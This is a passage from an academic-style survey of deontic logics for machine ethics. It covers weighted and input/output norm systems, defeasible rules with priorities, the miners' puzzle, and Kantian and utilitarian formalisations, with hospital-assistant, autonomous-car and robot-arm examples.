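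A ban can also apply without the agent realising it. If the assistant cannot rule out an allergy, the ban in the last row is in force. But the assistant believes the ban is in force only if it also believes that the hospital has such a rule, and it won't believe that if nobody loaded the rule.

### Stored norms and weighted violations

Engesser and Ciabattoni build their logic in stages. They start from their fragment of Chellas's logic, which has no obligations over "and" or "or" sentences. They then add explicit conditional norms, written O(p|q) and F(p|q). The notation resembles the dyadic operator of the ranking approach, but here O(p|q) is an entry that the designer stores, and no ranking of worlds determines whether it is true. Each entry obeys one axiom, and prohibitions have a matching one:

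(O(p|q) ∧ q) → Op

This is factual detachment. Storing the rule as an entry keeps the norm separate from the obligation it produces. It also avoids the defect of q → Op, which is true whenever q is false. Norms can also govern other norms. For example, O(F smoking | F drinking) requires a ban on smoking wherever drinking is forbidden.

Adding KD45 lets the conditions mention beliefs. In the last stage, each norm gets a positive whole number as its weight, and the agent picks the decision with the lowest total weight of violated norms. This method handles duties that arise after a violation. If the ban on leaking a diagnosis weighs 5 and the duty to notify the patient weighs 1, leaking and notifying gives a total of 5, while leaking and keeping quiet gives 6. The ban stays in force after the leak, so the violation still counts. Weights can also express priority between norms.

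The objective cost of a decision is the total number of violations given the actual facts. The subjective cost is the worst total among all the situations that fit the agent's beliefs. Engesser and Ciabattoni choose the worst case because assuming the best would be unrealistic and averaging would treat situations as equally likely when they may not be.

### The car, the ambulance and the cyclist

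In their main example, an autonomous car believes, correctly, that an ambulance is approaching from behind. Two norms apply:

- O(r|e), weight 1: move right (r) if an emergency vehicle is approaching (e).
- F(r|c), weight 2: do not move right if a cyclist is there (c).

The car has no belief either way about a cyclist.

| | No cyclist | Cyclist | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move right | 0 | 2 | 2 |
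| Stay put | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Subjectively, the car should stay put. If there is a cyclist, this is also objectively best. If there isn't, moving right is objectively best, and staying put delays the ambulance unnecessarily.

Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that the two optima coincide if the problem is both *local* and *truthful*. Roughly, a problem is local if every norm's condition refers only to the agent's own beliefs and the agent has settled beliefs about which norms exist. It is truthful if everything the agent believes about matters outside its control is correct. Under these conditions, the agent knows by introspection which norms apply, so no uncertain cases remain for the worst case to range over.

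They restate the car's norms to fit, giving each a weight of 1:

- O(r | B_a e ∧ ¬B̂_a c): move right if you believe an emergency vehicle is approaching and can rule out a cyclist.
- F(r | B̂_a c): do not move right if you cannot rule out a cyclist.

Suppose again that there is no cyclist but the car can't rule one out. Under the restated norms, moving to the right carries a penalty of 1 and staying put carries a penalty of 0 on both counts, so the optima agree. But the ambulance is still stuck behind the car. Staying put violated the original norms, and it doesn't violate the restated ones. The optima therefore agree partly because the restated norms require less of the car.

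Truthfulness does not make up for this, because it requires the car's beliefs to be true but doesn't require the car to have any. A car with no sensor on its right side has no false beliefs about cyclists there, and it can comply fully by never moving over.

Mistaken beliefs are a worse problem. If the car wrongly rules out a cyclist, moves right and hits one, it violates neither restated norm, even when violations are counted objectively. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that beliefs are true, but a designer can't assume that. It would be sensible to let the car decide by the restated norms and to use the original ones for the incident log, which should record both the delayed ambulance and the injured cyclist.

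### How hard the calculation is

Without beliefs, deciding whether a set of formulas in this logic can all be true together is NP-complete. A proposed solution is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. The same problem for ordinary propositional logic is also NP-complete, so adding norms does not put it in a harder complexity class. Engesser and Ciabattoni conjecture that adding beliefs makes the problem PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists generally expect to be harder.

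For local problems, they translate the agent's choice into weighted partial MaxSAT, a standard optimisation problem with "hard" clauses that a solution must satisfy and "soft" clauses that it may break for a penalty. The translation replaces each fixed belief with "true" or "false" and gives every norm n a variable z_n, which the hard clauses make true exactly when the decision violates n. Breaking the soft clause ¬z_n carries a penalty equal to the weight of n. In the restated example, the obligation cannot be violated and the prohibition is violated exactly when r is true, so the solver sets r to false and incurs no penalty.

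The translation takes polynomial time, but MaxSAT is NP-hard, so large problems could still be slow to solve. Engesser and Ciabattoni rely on the quality of existing solvers and have not yet implemented or tested the method. It would give designers something like the compiler that Wiegel lacked, though for a much smaller language than DEAL.

### The miners' puzzle

A worst-case rule ignores how likely each case is. Philosophers have debated duties under uncertainty using a puzzle that *Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane, 2010) traces through Derek Parfit to Donald Regan. Ten miners are trapped together in shaft A or shaft B, and the rescuers do not know which. Floodwater is coming, and there are only enough sandbags to block one shaft. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten, while blocking the wrong one drowns them all. If the rescuers block neither, the water divides and one miner drowns.

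They evidently ought to block neither. Yet these premises also seem true:

1. If the miners are in A, we ought to block A.
2. If the miners are in B, we ought to block B.
3. The miners are in A or in B.

It follows that the rescuers ought to block A or ought to block B.

An objectivist, for whom "ought" depends on all the facts, accepts this conclusion and denies that the rescuers ought to block neither. This doesn't help the rescuers, who don't have all the facts. They also can't aim for whatever is probably best, because they know that blocking neither is not the best option.

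A subjectivist, for whom "ought" depends on what the agent knows, rejects premises 1 and 2 and accepts only "if we *know* that the miners are in A, we ought to block A". Kolodny and MacFarlane object that this view cannot make sense of advice. Someone who knows that the miners are in A may tell the rescuers, "No, you ought to block A." She is disagreeing with them, not describing what their evidence supports. If "ought" had two senses, she and the rescuers would be using different ones and would not really disagree. Two senses would also be too few, because an adviser who understood the water flow but didn't know where the miners were would need a third.

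Kolodny and MacFarlane keep the premises and conclude that modus ponens is not generally valid for such conditionals. In *A Remark on Iffy Oughts*, Willer argues that the puzzle can be solved without giving up modus ponens. Caso (2026), in *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals*, tries to capture the same behaviour of "ought" while keeping standard possible-world meanings.

For someone writing rules for a program, the subjectivist version is the obvious choice, and it has the same form as the car's restated norms. The objection about advice matters less here, because a message from a trusted adviser changes the agent's beliefs and so changes its duty. Premises 1 and 2 would also make poor stored norms, because with equal weights, each of the three options violates one norm in the worst case. The agent would then have no reason to prefer the option that drowns one miner to those that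 may drown ten.

### Averaging over what the agent cannot tell apart

Cignarale (2026), in *From Actions to Obligations*, gives each possible world a number for how desirable it is. The expected deontic value of an action is the average over the worlds that the agent could not tell apart after performing it, and the agent ought to perform an action with the highest average. Counting lives saved, the miners' case comes out as follows:

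| | Miners in A | Miners in B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The rescuers therefore ought to block neither shaft. Horty's ranking would impose no duty, because none of the three choices is at least as good as the others wherever the miners are. A worst-case rule agrees with Cignarale's here, but they would disagree if blocking neither shaft saved only one miner. The worst-case rule would still favour blocking neither, because that guarantees one survivor. Cignarale's rule would favour blocking a shaft, which saves five miners on average. Since blocking shaft A and blocking shaft B tie, his operator would make both obligatory, although there are sandbags for only one. He regards multiple obligations as normal in deontic logic and leaves resolving them to other work.

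On his definition, "the agent ought to do x under condition p" is true if p holds after x and x has the highest average over everything the agent considers possible. The condition does not restrict which possibilities are averaged. So if the miners are in fact in A, it is true that the rescuers ought to block neither shaft "under the condition that the miners are in A", and false that they ought to block A under that condition.

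The averages also treat all worlds as equally likely, with probabilities left for future work. In Cignarale's hospital example, Alice must choose between two drugs. One almost always works but fails if the patient has a certain allergy, and the other works 40% of the time with or without the allergy. Alice does not know whether the patient has the allergy, so the first drug averages 50 and she ought to give it. A real hospital would know how common the allergy is. If one patient in twenty had it, the first drug would score 95, and the second would be better only if more than 60% of patients had it.

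Her colleague Bethany knows that this patient is allergic. If she tells Alice, the first drug's value drops to 0 and Alice ought to give the second. Bethany therefore ought to tell her.

### When ignorance is no excuse

Pacuit and colleagues had analysed much the same case, with Uma as the doctor and a nurse called Rebecca as the one who knows. On their definition, an agent is obliged to do an act if she alone can do it and she knows that it is good, meaning that every best continuation of events includes it. In another of their examples, Sam may be ill and Ann can tell Uma. They value a history at 2 if Sam stays well and Uma leaves him alone, 1 if he is ill and she treats him or if he is well and she embarrasses herself by offering to, and 0 if he is ill and goes untreated. Before Ann speaks, Uma cannot tell whether Sam is ill, and treating him is not best if he is well, so she has no duty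 to do it. Ann's message rules out the histories in which he is well, which gives Uma a duty to treat him. Ann has a duty to send the message because she knows that Uma will act on it.

An agent never loses a duty of this kind by learning more, because an act that is best in all the histories the agent considers possible is also best in any smaller set of them. But Uma loses her duty to inject the usual drug when Rebecca mentions the allergy. Pacuit and colleagues therefore add "default" obligations, which are based on justified belief about the most plausible histories and follow KD45 instead of S5. Grossi and colleagues (2021) revisit Uma's story using a logic with an operator for such changes of obligation.

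Under either definition, an assistant can avoid the duty to inform by leaving test results unread. Formula (2) has the same loophole, partly because of where it puts the condition. These definitions put the condition in the right place, but the loophole remains. Pacuit and colleagues recognize that some ignorance is culpable. They write that if a patient has a heart attack in her hospital bed, the hospital "cannot plead ignorance", because it has an obligation to be aware of her condition at all times. But they leave this case out of their formal treatment because they see it as a matter of setting up the right procedures.

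A duty to find out is hard to state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Paradox of Epistemic Obligation* describes a puzzle by Lennart Åqvist in which a guard ought to know that the bank is being robbed. Knowledge implies truth, so by inheritance the bank ought to be robbed. A duty to know *whether* it is being robbed avoids this, because it implies only, about the robbery, that it ought to be happening or not happening. But that duty has the form O(K_a p ∨ K_a ¬p), which Engesser and Ciabattoni's language excludes both because O cannot apply to a disjunction and because no norm can require an agent to have a belief.

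Their language does allow a norm under which ignorance triggers a duty instead of cancelling one. For example, if the assistant can't rule out either that a patient's condition has changed or that it hasn't, it must open her latest results. This is only a duty to look. The assistant fulfils it even if the file is unreadable, because nothing in the logic connects opening a file with coming to believe what is in it. The designer also has to limit how often the norm applies, because a patient's condition can always have changed in the last minute, and an assistant that took the norm literally would open files continuously and do nothing else.

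## Explicit rules, exceptions and conflicts

Engesser and Ciabattoni store each norm separately from the obligations it produces, but a norm in their logic is still a formula, so it is true or false. Most philosophers think norms are neither. An order such as "send the letter tonight" can be wise or unfair, but nobody would call it true. In the 1930s the Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen pointed out that this creates a problem for logic. An inference is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, so sentences without truth values can't be premises or conclusions of a valid inference. Yet "send nothing to the insurer" seems to imply "do not send this blood test to the insurer". Logicians call this Jørgensen's dilemma.

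### Can one command follow from another?

Jørgensen favoured a proposal by Walter Dubislav, in which one draws a conclusion from a command by describing the world where somebody has carried it out, working out what follows, and turning the result back into a command. This handles the blood test, but it also allows "mail the letter or burn it" to be derived from "mail the letter". Dubislav also allowed facts as extra premises, which causes further trouble. Hansen illustrates this in *Is there a Logic of Imperatives?* with an example he credits to Philippa Foot. If someone has orders to support his aged parents and can do so only by robbing somebody, it follows that he has orders to rob somebody.

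Others think norms can be true or false. Georges Kalinowski observed that people readily say it is true that slander is prohibited. Hansen thinks this confuses truth with validity. A norm is valid when a society recognises it as in force. According to *Norms, Normative Utterances, and Normative Propositions*, issuing a norm in the right circumstances makes its content true, so the ordinary logic of truth applies to that content.

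Hansen concludes that commands have no logic of their own, but people can reason about what is obligatory according to the commands somebody has given. For example, the statement "Under the hospital's rules, the assistant ought to send the letter" is true or false, depending on the rules and the facts. A program can therefore store the norms as plain data and compute the obligations from them.

Storing the rules themselves, rather than only the obligations that follow from them, suits an agent whose rules other people issue, amend and repeal. Suppose a national law and a ward policy both require encrypted letters, and the ward repeals its policy. A program that had stored both rules could delete the policy, recompute, and still derive the obligation to encrypt from the law. If it had stored only the obligation, it would have no basis for deciding whether to delete it.

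### Rules as pairs

In *What is Input/Output Logic?*, Makinson and van der Torre (2003) write a norm as a pair (a, x), which means that if a is the case, x ought to be. A pair is not a formula, so it has no truth value and is never negated.

Let G be the set of norms and A the set of facts. Cn(A) is everything that follows from A in classical logic. G(Cn(A)) is the list of every x whose condition a is in Cn(A). The basic output operation is:

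out₁(G, A) = Cn(G(Cn(A)))

The program works out what follows from the facts, looks up the rules that apply, and works out what follows from their conclusions. Makinson and van der Torre compare logic here to a "secretarial assistant" that prepares the input and unpacks the output. A sentence is obligatory if it is in the output.

Take four hospital rules, where t is any tautology:

1. (t, ¬i): the insurer does not get the diagnosis.
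2. (c, g): if the patient's condition has changed, the GP gets a report.
3. (g, f): if the GP gets a report, a copy goes on file.
4. (i, n): if the insurer gets the diagnosis, the patient gets a breach notice.

If the only fact is c, rules 1 and 2 apply, so ¬i and g are obligatory. The fact c is not in the output, since nothing requires the patient's condition to change. Rule 3 does not apply, because the report is obligatory but nobody has sent it yet.

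A stronger operation, out₃, feeds obligations back in as inputs, so it also derives the duty to have the copy on file. This step, called deontic detachment, is risky when the rules bind different agents. Pigozzi and van der Torre discuss an example in which John owes Peter $1,000, and Peter must write a receipt if John pays. John ought to pay, but Peter doesn't have to write the receipt until John does. They propose recording which agent controls each sentence and letting an agent build only on its own duties. The assistant could then prepare the file copy before sending its own report, but could not close a case just because the GP's practice ought to have confirmed receipt.

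Another operation, out₂, allows reasoning by cases. If two wards both require a pharmacist's check, and the assistant knows only that the patient is on one of them, out₁ yields no obligation, while out₂ yields an obligation to have the check done. But out₂ would give the wrong answer for the trapped miners, because it yields an obligation to block one shaft or the other.

### Leaks and conflicts

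Suppose the insurer has obtained the diagnosis, so the facts are c and i. The basic output now contains ¬i, g and n. The duty to keep the diagnosis from the insurer contradicts the facts and is no longer useful.

In *Constraints for Input/Output Logics* (2001), Makinson and van der Torre remedy this by finding the largest subsets of the rules whose output is consistent with the facts. Here the only such subset is rules 2, 3 and 4, so the assistant ought to report to the GP and send the patient a notice. Rule 1 is still in the store, so an auditor can compare it with the facts and find the violation.

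Now suppose there has been no leak, but the GP is Dr Jansen, who also advises the insurer. Any report to the GP reaches the insurer, so g → i is a fact, and rules 1 and 2 cannot both be satisfied. There are two largest subsets, one without rule 1 and one without rule 2. Pigozzi and van der Torre describe two ways to continue:

- A *bold*, or credulous, reasoner counts a sentence as obligatory if at least one subset requires it. Reporting is obligatory, and so is keeping the diagnosis from the insurer, but doing both is not.
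- A *sceptical* reasoner counts a sentence as obligatory only if every subset requires it. Neither duty survives, but g ∨ ¬i does, so the assistant must still satisfy at least one of the two rules. It may not leak the diagnosis to the insurer and leave the GP uninformed.

Either way, the conflict doesn't affect unrelated obligations. A ban on deleting files belongs to both subsets and stays in force, whereas in SDL the same conflict made deletion obligatory. Rules that don't conflict can still be combined, which Chellas's logic does not allow. If the insurer asks about the patient's heart, the bans on answering "yes" and "no" remain in the same subset and together require the assistant to give neither answer.

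Such conflicts occur in practice. Pigozzi and van der Torre mention that US anti-terror law required the money-transfer network SWIFT to disclose customer information, while European law forbade the disclosure.

The method is sensitive to wording, as Makinson and van der Torre admit. Suppose that under one rule, neither the insurer nor the police may have the diagnosis. Once the insurer has it, the method discards the whole rule, including the part about the police. Splitting the rule in two fixes this. But suppose another rule requires that, after a leak to the insurer, the patient gets a notice and the police get the file, diagnosis included. The separate ban on telling the police now conflicts with that rule, so a sceptical assistant no longer has a duty to notify the patient. Makinson and van der Torre consider splitting all rules automatically, but say this "looks suspiciously like hacking".

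### Rules that give way

The hospital may have already decided which of two rules should win. Defeasible deontic logic records such decisions as a ranking of the rules, written r2 > r1 when r2 is stronger. It has three kinds of rule:

- A *strict* rule, a → x, has no exceptions. Anyone on the cardiac ward is an inpatient.
- A *defeasible* rule, a ⇒ x, supports x unless an opposing rule stops it. The subscript O or P on the arrow shows whether the conclusion is a duty or a permission.
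- A *defeater*, a ⇝ x, can block the conclusion ¬x but can never establish x.

*Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) defines when a duty is provable. In slightly simplified form, x is obligatory if a rule that makes x obligatory applies, and every applicable rule for ¬x is weaker than some applicable rule for x.

For the paramedic who asks about the collapsed patient's diabetes, the rules are:

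- r1: private data ⇒_O ¬tell
- r2: private data, emergency ⇒_O tell
- r2 > r1

On an ordinary day only r1 applies, and the assistant must not tell. In an emergency both rules apply. The assistant can then prove a duty to tell, because r2 beats r1. It can't prove a duty to keep quiet, because r2 opposes that duty and no rule supporting it beats r2.

If the designer forgets the ranking, neither duty is provable. The designer might also have written the emergency rule as a permission (⇒_P) or as a defeater, with these results in an emergency:

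| Emergency rule | No ranking | Emergency rule ranked higher |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to tell | no ban, no duty | duty to tell |
| Permission to tell | no ban, no explicit permission | explicit permission |
| Defeater | no ban | no ban |

Even an unranked exception lifts the ban. This helps the paramedic, but it also means a badly drafted exception can disable a privacy rule without anyone deciding that it should.

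Exceptions can have exceptions, as *Stable Normative Explanations* (2023) points out. Suppose a rule r3, with r3 > r2, forbids telling if the patient is conscious and refuses. If she does refuse, the ban returns. The original ban, r1, is still weaker than r2, but r3 overrides r2, which would otherwise override r1.

The logic also has a separate operator, ⊗, for duties that apply when another duty is violated. The rule ⇒_O ¬i ⊗ n makes it obligatory to keep the diagnosis from the insurer and, if that duty is violated, to notify the patient. After a leak, the assistant can prove both duties, so the ban on disclosure stays in force. If the patient consented and a stronger rule permits disclosure, the ban does not apply and the assistant does not have to notify the patient. The assistant can therefore log a leak differently from a disclosure with consent.

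Governatori and colleagues find the same structure in Australian credit law, which forbids credit activity, sets a penalty of 2,000 units, and exempts licence holders. In their account, someone who satisfies a later part of a ⊗ rule still complies with the rule, though to a lower degree. For example, a customer who pays late, with the interest the contract demands, has complied with the contract. A hospital probably doesn't want "leaked, then notified" to count as compliance, so its auditors should count violated duties rather than completed rules.

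### A robot arm with a rule book

Governatori and colleagues prove that the time needed to compute all conclusions grows only in proportion to the size of the rule set. This makes the logic fast enough to run inside an agent, whereas Wiegel doubted that running combined modal logics there was practical. Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, tested the logic on a simulated robot arm that pushes a cube across a three-by-three grid. One of about a dozen rules bans the cube from the centre cell, and a stronger rule permits it there when a sign is green. The arm discards any planned push that it predicts will break a rule.

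The exception worked as intended. The arm pushed the cube into the centre on 7.4% of possible occasions when the ban was in force, against 53.5% when the sign permitted it. Each legal decision took 16.6 milliseconds, while planning an action took 12.5 seconds. Overall, the cube stayed out of forbidden cells in 64.7% of 400 runs, 5.9 times as often as with an arm that ignored the rules.

Most of the remaining violations occurred because the arm misjudged where the cube was or would end up. An arm that knew the exact positions complied in 93% of runs. The same errors also led the arm to infer duties it didn't have. In 68 of the 129 cases where it concluded that it had to move the cube out of the centre, the cube wasn't there.

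Waldner and colleagues also added a rule in the middle of each run, requiring the cube to return to its starting cell and turning off the green sign. In 152 runs the cube was in the centre when the rule was added, and in 112 of these it had been there legally until then. A repair rule got it out by the next step in 114 of the 152. A hospital that amends its rules while letters are in transit would have the same problem, so an amendment should specify what happens to actions already under way.

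### Duties that count without being final

The British philosopher W. D. Ross (not the Alf Ross of the letter paradox) gave the best-known philosophical account of such conflicts in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He listed several basic duties, including keeping promises, repairing wrongs, showing gratitude and not harming others. Each is a *prima facie* duty: it always counts in favour of an act, but a weightier duty can override it. If you have promised to meet a friend but come across an accident where you can help, helping is your actual duty. The promise still matters, so you owe your friend an explanation.

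Stored norms correspond roughly to Ross's prima facie duties, and the obligations a program derives from them correspond to actual duties. Pigozzi and van der Torre suggest that bold reasoning can list the prima facie duties and sceptical reasoning the actual ones. The logics don't automatically derive the further duties that arise when a duty is overridden. When r2 overrides r1, nothing requires the assistant to limit what it tells the paramedic or to inform the patient afterwards, so the designer has to write those duties as further rules.

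John Horty's 2012 book *Reasons as Defaults* gives a closer match. A default rule is *triggered* if its condition holds, and that condition is then a reason for the rule's conclusion. A default is *conflicted* if the conclusions already accepted contradict it, and *defeated* if a stronger triggered default opposes it. Roughly, an acceptable set of defaults contains exactly those that are triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated. In the emergency, the only acceptable set contains the rule to tell. Privacy is still a reason against telling, because its default is triggered, but that default is defeated.

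Without a ranking, there are two acceptable sets, one that supports telling and one that supports keeping quiet. Horty considers two ways of deriving duties from these sets. An agent could be required to do whatever at least one set supports, or only what all of them support. He also lets defaults support conclusions about the ranking itself, so an agent can reason that one rule outranks another because it comes from a higher authority.

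Ross thought some duties were generally more stringent than others but relied on judgement to weigh them in a particular case, so he would not have accepted a fixed ranking as a full account of morality.

### Where the priorities come from

In a small system, the designer can write the priorities down. Designers can also borrow general priorities from law, where a higher authority usually prevails over a lower one, a later rule over an earlier one, and a specific rule over a general one. These principles can conflict, for example when a new general privacy law contradicts an old specific rule about ambulances. *Revision of Defeasible Logic Preferences* (2012) studies changes to the priorities between rules, which can reverse an outcome even when the rules stay the same.

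A program can also learn priorities from past decisions. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, notes that people often have to write norms by hand, and that finding the reasons that cancel a norm, or restore it after an exception, may be even harder. He proposes an algorithm that extracts those reasons from data. He builds on Jiminy, a system that weighs arguments from several parties, such as the user, the manufacturer and the police. This makes their disagreement explicit, but someone still has to decide how much each party's arguments count.

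Sometimes neither of two conflicting duties ranks above the other. Pigozzi and van der Torre give two examples from philosophy. Jean-Paul Sartre's student had to choose between staying with his ailing mother and joining the resistance, and the two duties may be incomparable. Someone who has the same obligation to each of two identical twins, but can fulfil only one, faces duties of equal weight.

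Bold reasoning makes sense for the twins, because helping either is better than helping neither. Sceptical reasoning over sets of rules also works, since it requires the agent to help one twin or the other. The rule language of Governatori and colleagues has no "or", so it cannot express that duty.

In the case of Dr Jansen's letter, the assistant should ask a person, because somebody at the hospital can make the missing decision. To do so, it must distinguish a conflict, where two rules cancel out, from a gap, where no rule mentions the act. A sceptical reasoner may find no duty and no ban in either case. An assistant that treats both as permission will do whatever suits its other goals.

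Waldner and colleagues designed their robot arm to stop when its rules conflict. When the sign is red, one rule forbids the centre cell, another requires it, and neither is stronger. A third rule then forbids moving. Stopping is a sensible default for an arm handling a cube, but doing nothing may be the most dangerous option for an assistant on a call with a paramedic, so the hospital has to choose a default for each kind of conflict.

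### The particularist objection

Moral particularists doubt that any finite set of ranked rules can give the right answer in every case. The best-known of them, Jonathan Dancy, argues that a consideration that favours an act in one case may be irrelevant in another, or even count against the act. He denies Ross's view that a promise always counts in favour of keeping it.

A patient's request for her own records is normally a reason to send them. If her violent husband is standing over her and dictating the request, it stops being a reason to send them, rather than being a reason that privacy outweighs, and it may be a reason to raise an alarm. Ranking "send what patients request" below "protect privacy" would give the right result in this case but would also block ordinary requests.

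Horty replies that rules can handle reasons that change in this way. His system includes rules that exclude other rules, so the fact that a request was coerced can remove it from the list of reasons without changing any ranking. This shows that Dancy's examples don't by themselves rule out a system of principles. A particularist can answer that the list of circumstances that exclude a reason never ends.

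Designers can reply that an assistant doesn't need principles for every possible case, because it handles a few kinds of data and recipient. The hospital can test the assistant's rules on the cases that arise there and refer the rest to staff. Wiegel similarly limited his optimism to small domains. The robot arm, with nine cells and one sign, shows how well a ranking can work when the rules name almost every relevant feature.

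The weakest part of the reply is its reliance on the assistant to recognise when a case falls outside its domain. If the rules have no term for coercion, the assistant cannot distinguish the dictated request from an ordinary one. Both yield a clear duty to send the records, with no conflict or gap to make the assistant ask for help. The hospital can reduce this risk by having staff review a sample of the decisions that seemed easy, and by adding a term and a rule whenever they find a case the assistant misread.

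## Turning moral theories into axioms

A hospital that adds a rule whenever its staff find a case the agent misread has to wait for the agent to make a mistake. To avoid this, some researchers try to encode a moral theory, so that an agent can work out whether an act is permissible even if nobody has listed it.

### Kant's test as a procedure

Immanuel Kant's Formula of the Universal Law looks almost like an algorithm. An agent starts with a maxim of the form "I will do this act for this purpose", imagines a world in which everyone acts on it, and rejects the maxim if that leads to a contradiction. The formula mentions no particular acts, so a designer who could program it would not need a list of duties.

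*Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) describes three options that Tom Powers discussed in 2006 for turning a moral theory into axioms. A machine could test maxims one at a time and sort them into deontic categories. It could use a default logic to add common-sense knowledge about what would defeat a maxim. Or it could build a consistent system of maxims and revise it whenever it adopted a new one. Powers did not implement any of these options.

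Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, state the test more exactly. They write an agent's reasoning as an "action plan" C ⇒ A, meaning that the agent takes conditions C as sufficient reason to do A. Agent a's plan passes only if

◇P(C(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ ∀x(C(x) ⇒ A(x)))

Here P means "it is physically possible that", not "it is permitted that", and ◇ means "a can rationally believe that". The agent must be able to rationally believe that it could still do A for these reasons if everyone with the same reasons did A. A shoplifter who takes a watch because he wants one and can get away with it fails the test. If everyone with the same reasons took one, the shop would lock the watches up and he could no longer get away with it.

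The hospital assistant could apply this test when the insurer asks about a patient's heart. If every hospital answered "no" to hide a heart condition, insurers would stop believing the answer, and it would hide nothing. Declining to answer only when there is something to hide fails for the same reason. Declining every such question passes, because a refusal then reveals nothing, so the assistant can arrive at this sensible rule without anyone at the hospital having written it.

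However, the formula contains none of the reasoning about how shops and insurers react. Hooker and Kim leave that to the programmer, and they implemented nothing. A follow-up, *Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021), proposes deriving a "test proposition" from each rule and using empirical methods, including machine learning, to judge whether it is true. This separates the moral principle from the factual forecast, but no one has data from the world the forecast concerns, where everybody steals.

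### A false promise, step by step

*Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, 2026) puts more of the reasoning into the logic. In the Formula of the Universal Law Logic, or FULL, the operators for "permissible", "impermissible" and "obligatory" apply to an act together with its purpose. FULL can therefore forbid cutting someone open to get her job but permit a surgeon to cut open a willing patient to save her life.

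In Olson's main example, Karli wants money to travel and considers promising to repay her friend Jan without intending to. Her maxim is:

M = For(Does(karli, falsePromise(jan)), HasTravelMoney(karli))

To universalise it, FULL replaces the names with variables:

UL(M) = ∀x(Wills(x, HasTravelMoney(x)) → ∃y Does(x, falsePromise(y)))

In words, everyone who wants travel money makes a false promise to somebody. M is permissible if and only if Karli can will both M and UL(M) without contradiction. Olson supplies three background facts:

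- **B1:** Somebody else also wants travel money.
- **B2:** A promise to repay gets the money only if the other person believes it.
- **B3:** People believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones.

In FULL, an agent who wills something also wills whatever follows from it. The proof then runs as follows:

1. Karli wills UL(M), so by B1 she wills a world where somebody else makes a false promise.
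2. By B3, nobody in that world believes promises to repay.
3. By B2, her promise to Jan does not get her the money.
4. Karli also wills M. Acting for a purpose implies in FULL that the act causes the purpose, so her promise does get her the money.
5. Lines 3 and 4 contradict each other, so M is impermissible.

The conclusion is right, but the proof doesn't need the universal law. Karli's own false promise is part of M, and by B3 a single false promise destroys everyone's trust, so the contradiction follows from M alone. If the background facts included one false promise by anybody, the same reasoning would also make it impermissible to borrow money honestly.

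Olson, citing Powers, recognises that the practice of promising survives occasional breaches, and that a logic whose only quantifiers are "all" and "some" cannot express this. Olson proposes adding quantifiers such as "most".

Two further proofs do depend on universalisation. If Karli murders a rival candidate to get a job and keep it, in the universalised world somebody who wants the job murders Karli, and she doesn't keep it. If she never helps anyone so as to have more leisure, in the universalised world nobody helps her. Olson assumes that everyone needs some help to stay alive and that only the living can will anything.

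All three proofs are on paper, although Singh had already tested a Kantian formalisation in the theorem prover Isabelle in 2022, using Carmo and Jones's logic. Automating FULL would be hard because a maxim is permissible only if no contradiction follows, and no general procedure can establish the absence of a contradiction in a logic with quantifiers.

### Describing the act

Suppose Olson replaces B3 with "people believe such promises only if most of them are honest". One lie no longer destroys trust, so universalisation matters, but the result also depends on how the maxim is described. Karli may be the only person who wants money for her cousin's wedding in Oslo on 14 May. If so, she is the only liar in the imagined world, most promises are honest, and her maxim passes. Replacing names with variables prevents this only if the designer entered "Oslo" and "cousin" as names, rather than building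 them into a predicate such as HasWeddingMoney.

Hooker and Kim require an action plan to be as general as the agent's actual reasons. They describe an ambulance driver who uses his siren without an emergency because he is late for a meeting with his boss. A plan limited to that situation would pass their test because the situation is so rare. But it isn't his real plan, since he would also use the siren if he were late to collect his children from day care. His reason is that it is important to be on time, and a plan based on that reason fails because the city would crack down if every driver acted on it.

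To apply this requirement, someone has to know what the agent would do in other situations. This is easier to find out for a program than for a driver, because the designer can run the program on those situations. Even so, Hooker and Kim leave finding the most general plan to people.

Descriptions can also be too broad. Olson notes that murdering Jan could truthfully be described as destroying a collection of cells, and that the maxim might then pass. A broad description can also forbid something harmless. If a driver carrying a dying patient has his reason recorded as "it is important to be on time", his use of the siren fails, just as it does for the employee who is running late. Olson concedes that choosing the right description probably still takes moral judgement, which FULL was meant to reduce the need for.

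### Two robots in intensive care

The best-known attempt to run a utilitarian logic uses the one developed by Horty, in which an agent ought to do whatever all its best choices guarantee. Yuko Murakami gave this logic axioms in 2004 and showed that a program can decide which formulas are valid. Arkoudas, Bringsjord and Bello then encoded the axioms in a proof system called Athena. *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) explains the approach with a case set in a hospital in 2020.

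Two robots work overnight in intensive care. Robot R1 looks after patient H1, who is on life support but is expected to recover. Robot R2 looks after H2, who is in extreme pain and needs a very costly drug. R1 could end H1's life support to obtain organs for five people who will otherwise die. R2 could delay H2's drug to save the hospital money. The hospital is considering four ethical codes:

| Code | R1's duty | R2's duty |
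|---|---|---|
| J | end life support | none stated |
| J* | end life support | delay the drug |
| O | none stated | do not delay the drug |
| O* | do not end life support | do not delay the drug |

Bringsjord and colleagues also rank the outcomes:

| | R2 gives the drug on time | R2 delays it |
|---|---|---|
| R1 maintains life support | best | bad |
| R1 ends life support | very bad | worst |

The overseers then use the prover to check whether each code implies the best outcome. Only O* does, since J and J* require R1 to end life support and O contains no instruction for R1.

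To get from duties to outcomes, the proof assumes that if a robot ought to see to it that it ought to do something, it does that thing. In Horty's logic, an obligation that holds at a moment holds whichever choice the agent makes, so whenever a robot ought to do something, it also ought to see to it that it ought to do it. The assumption therefore means that the robots do everything they ought to do. Like Mally's principle that whatever is obligatory is true, it leaves no way to represent a robot that fails to do what it ought to do.

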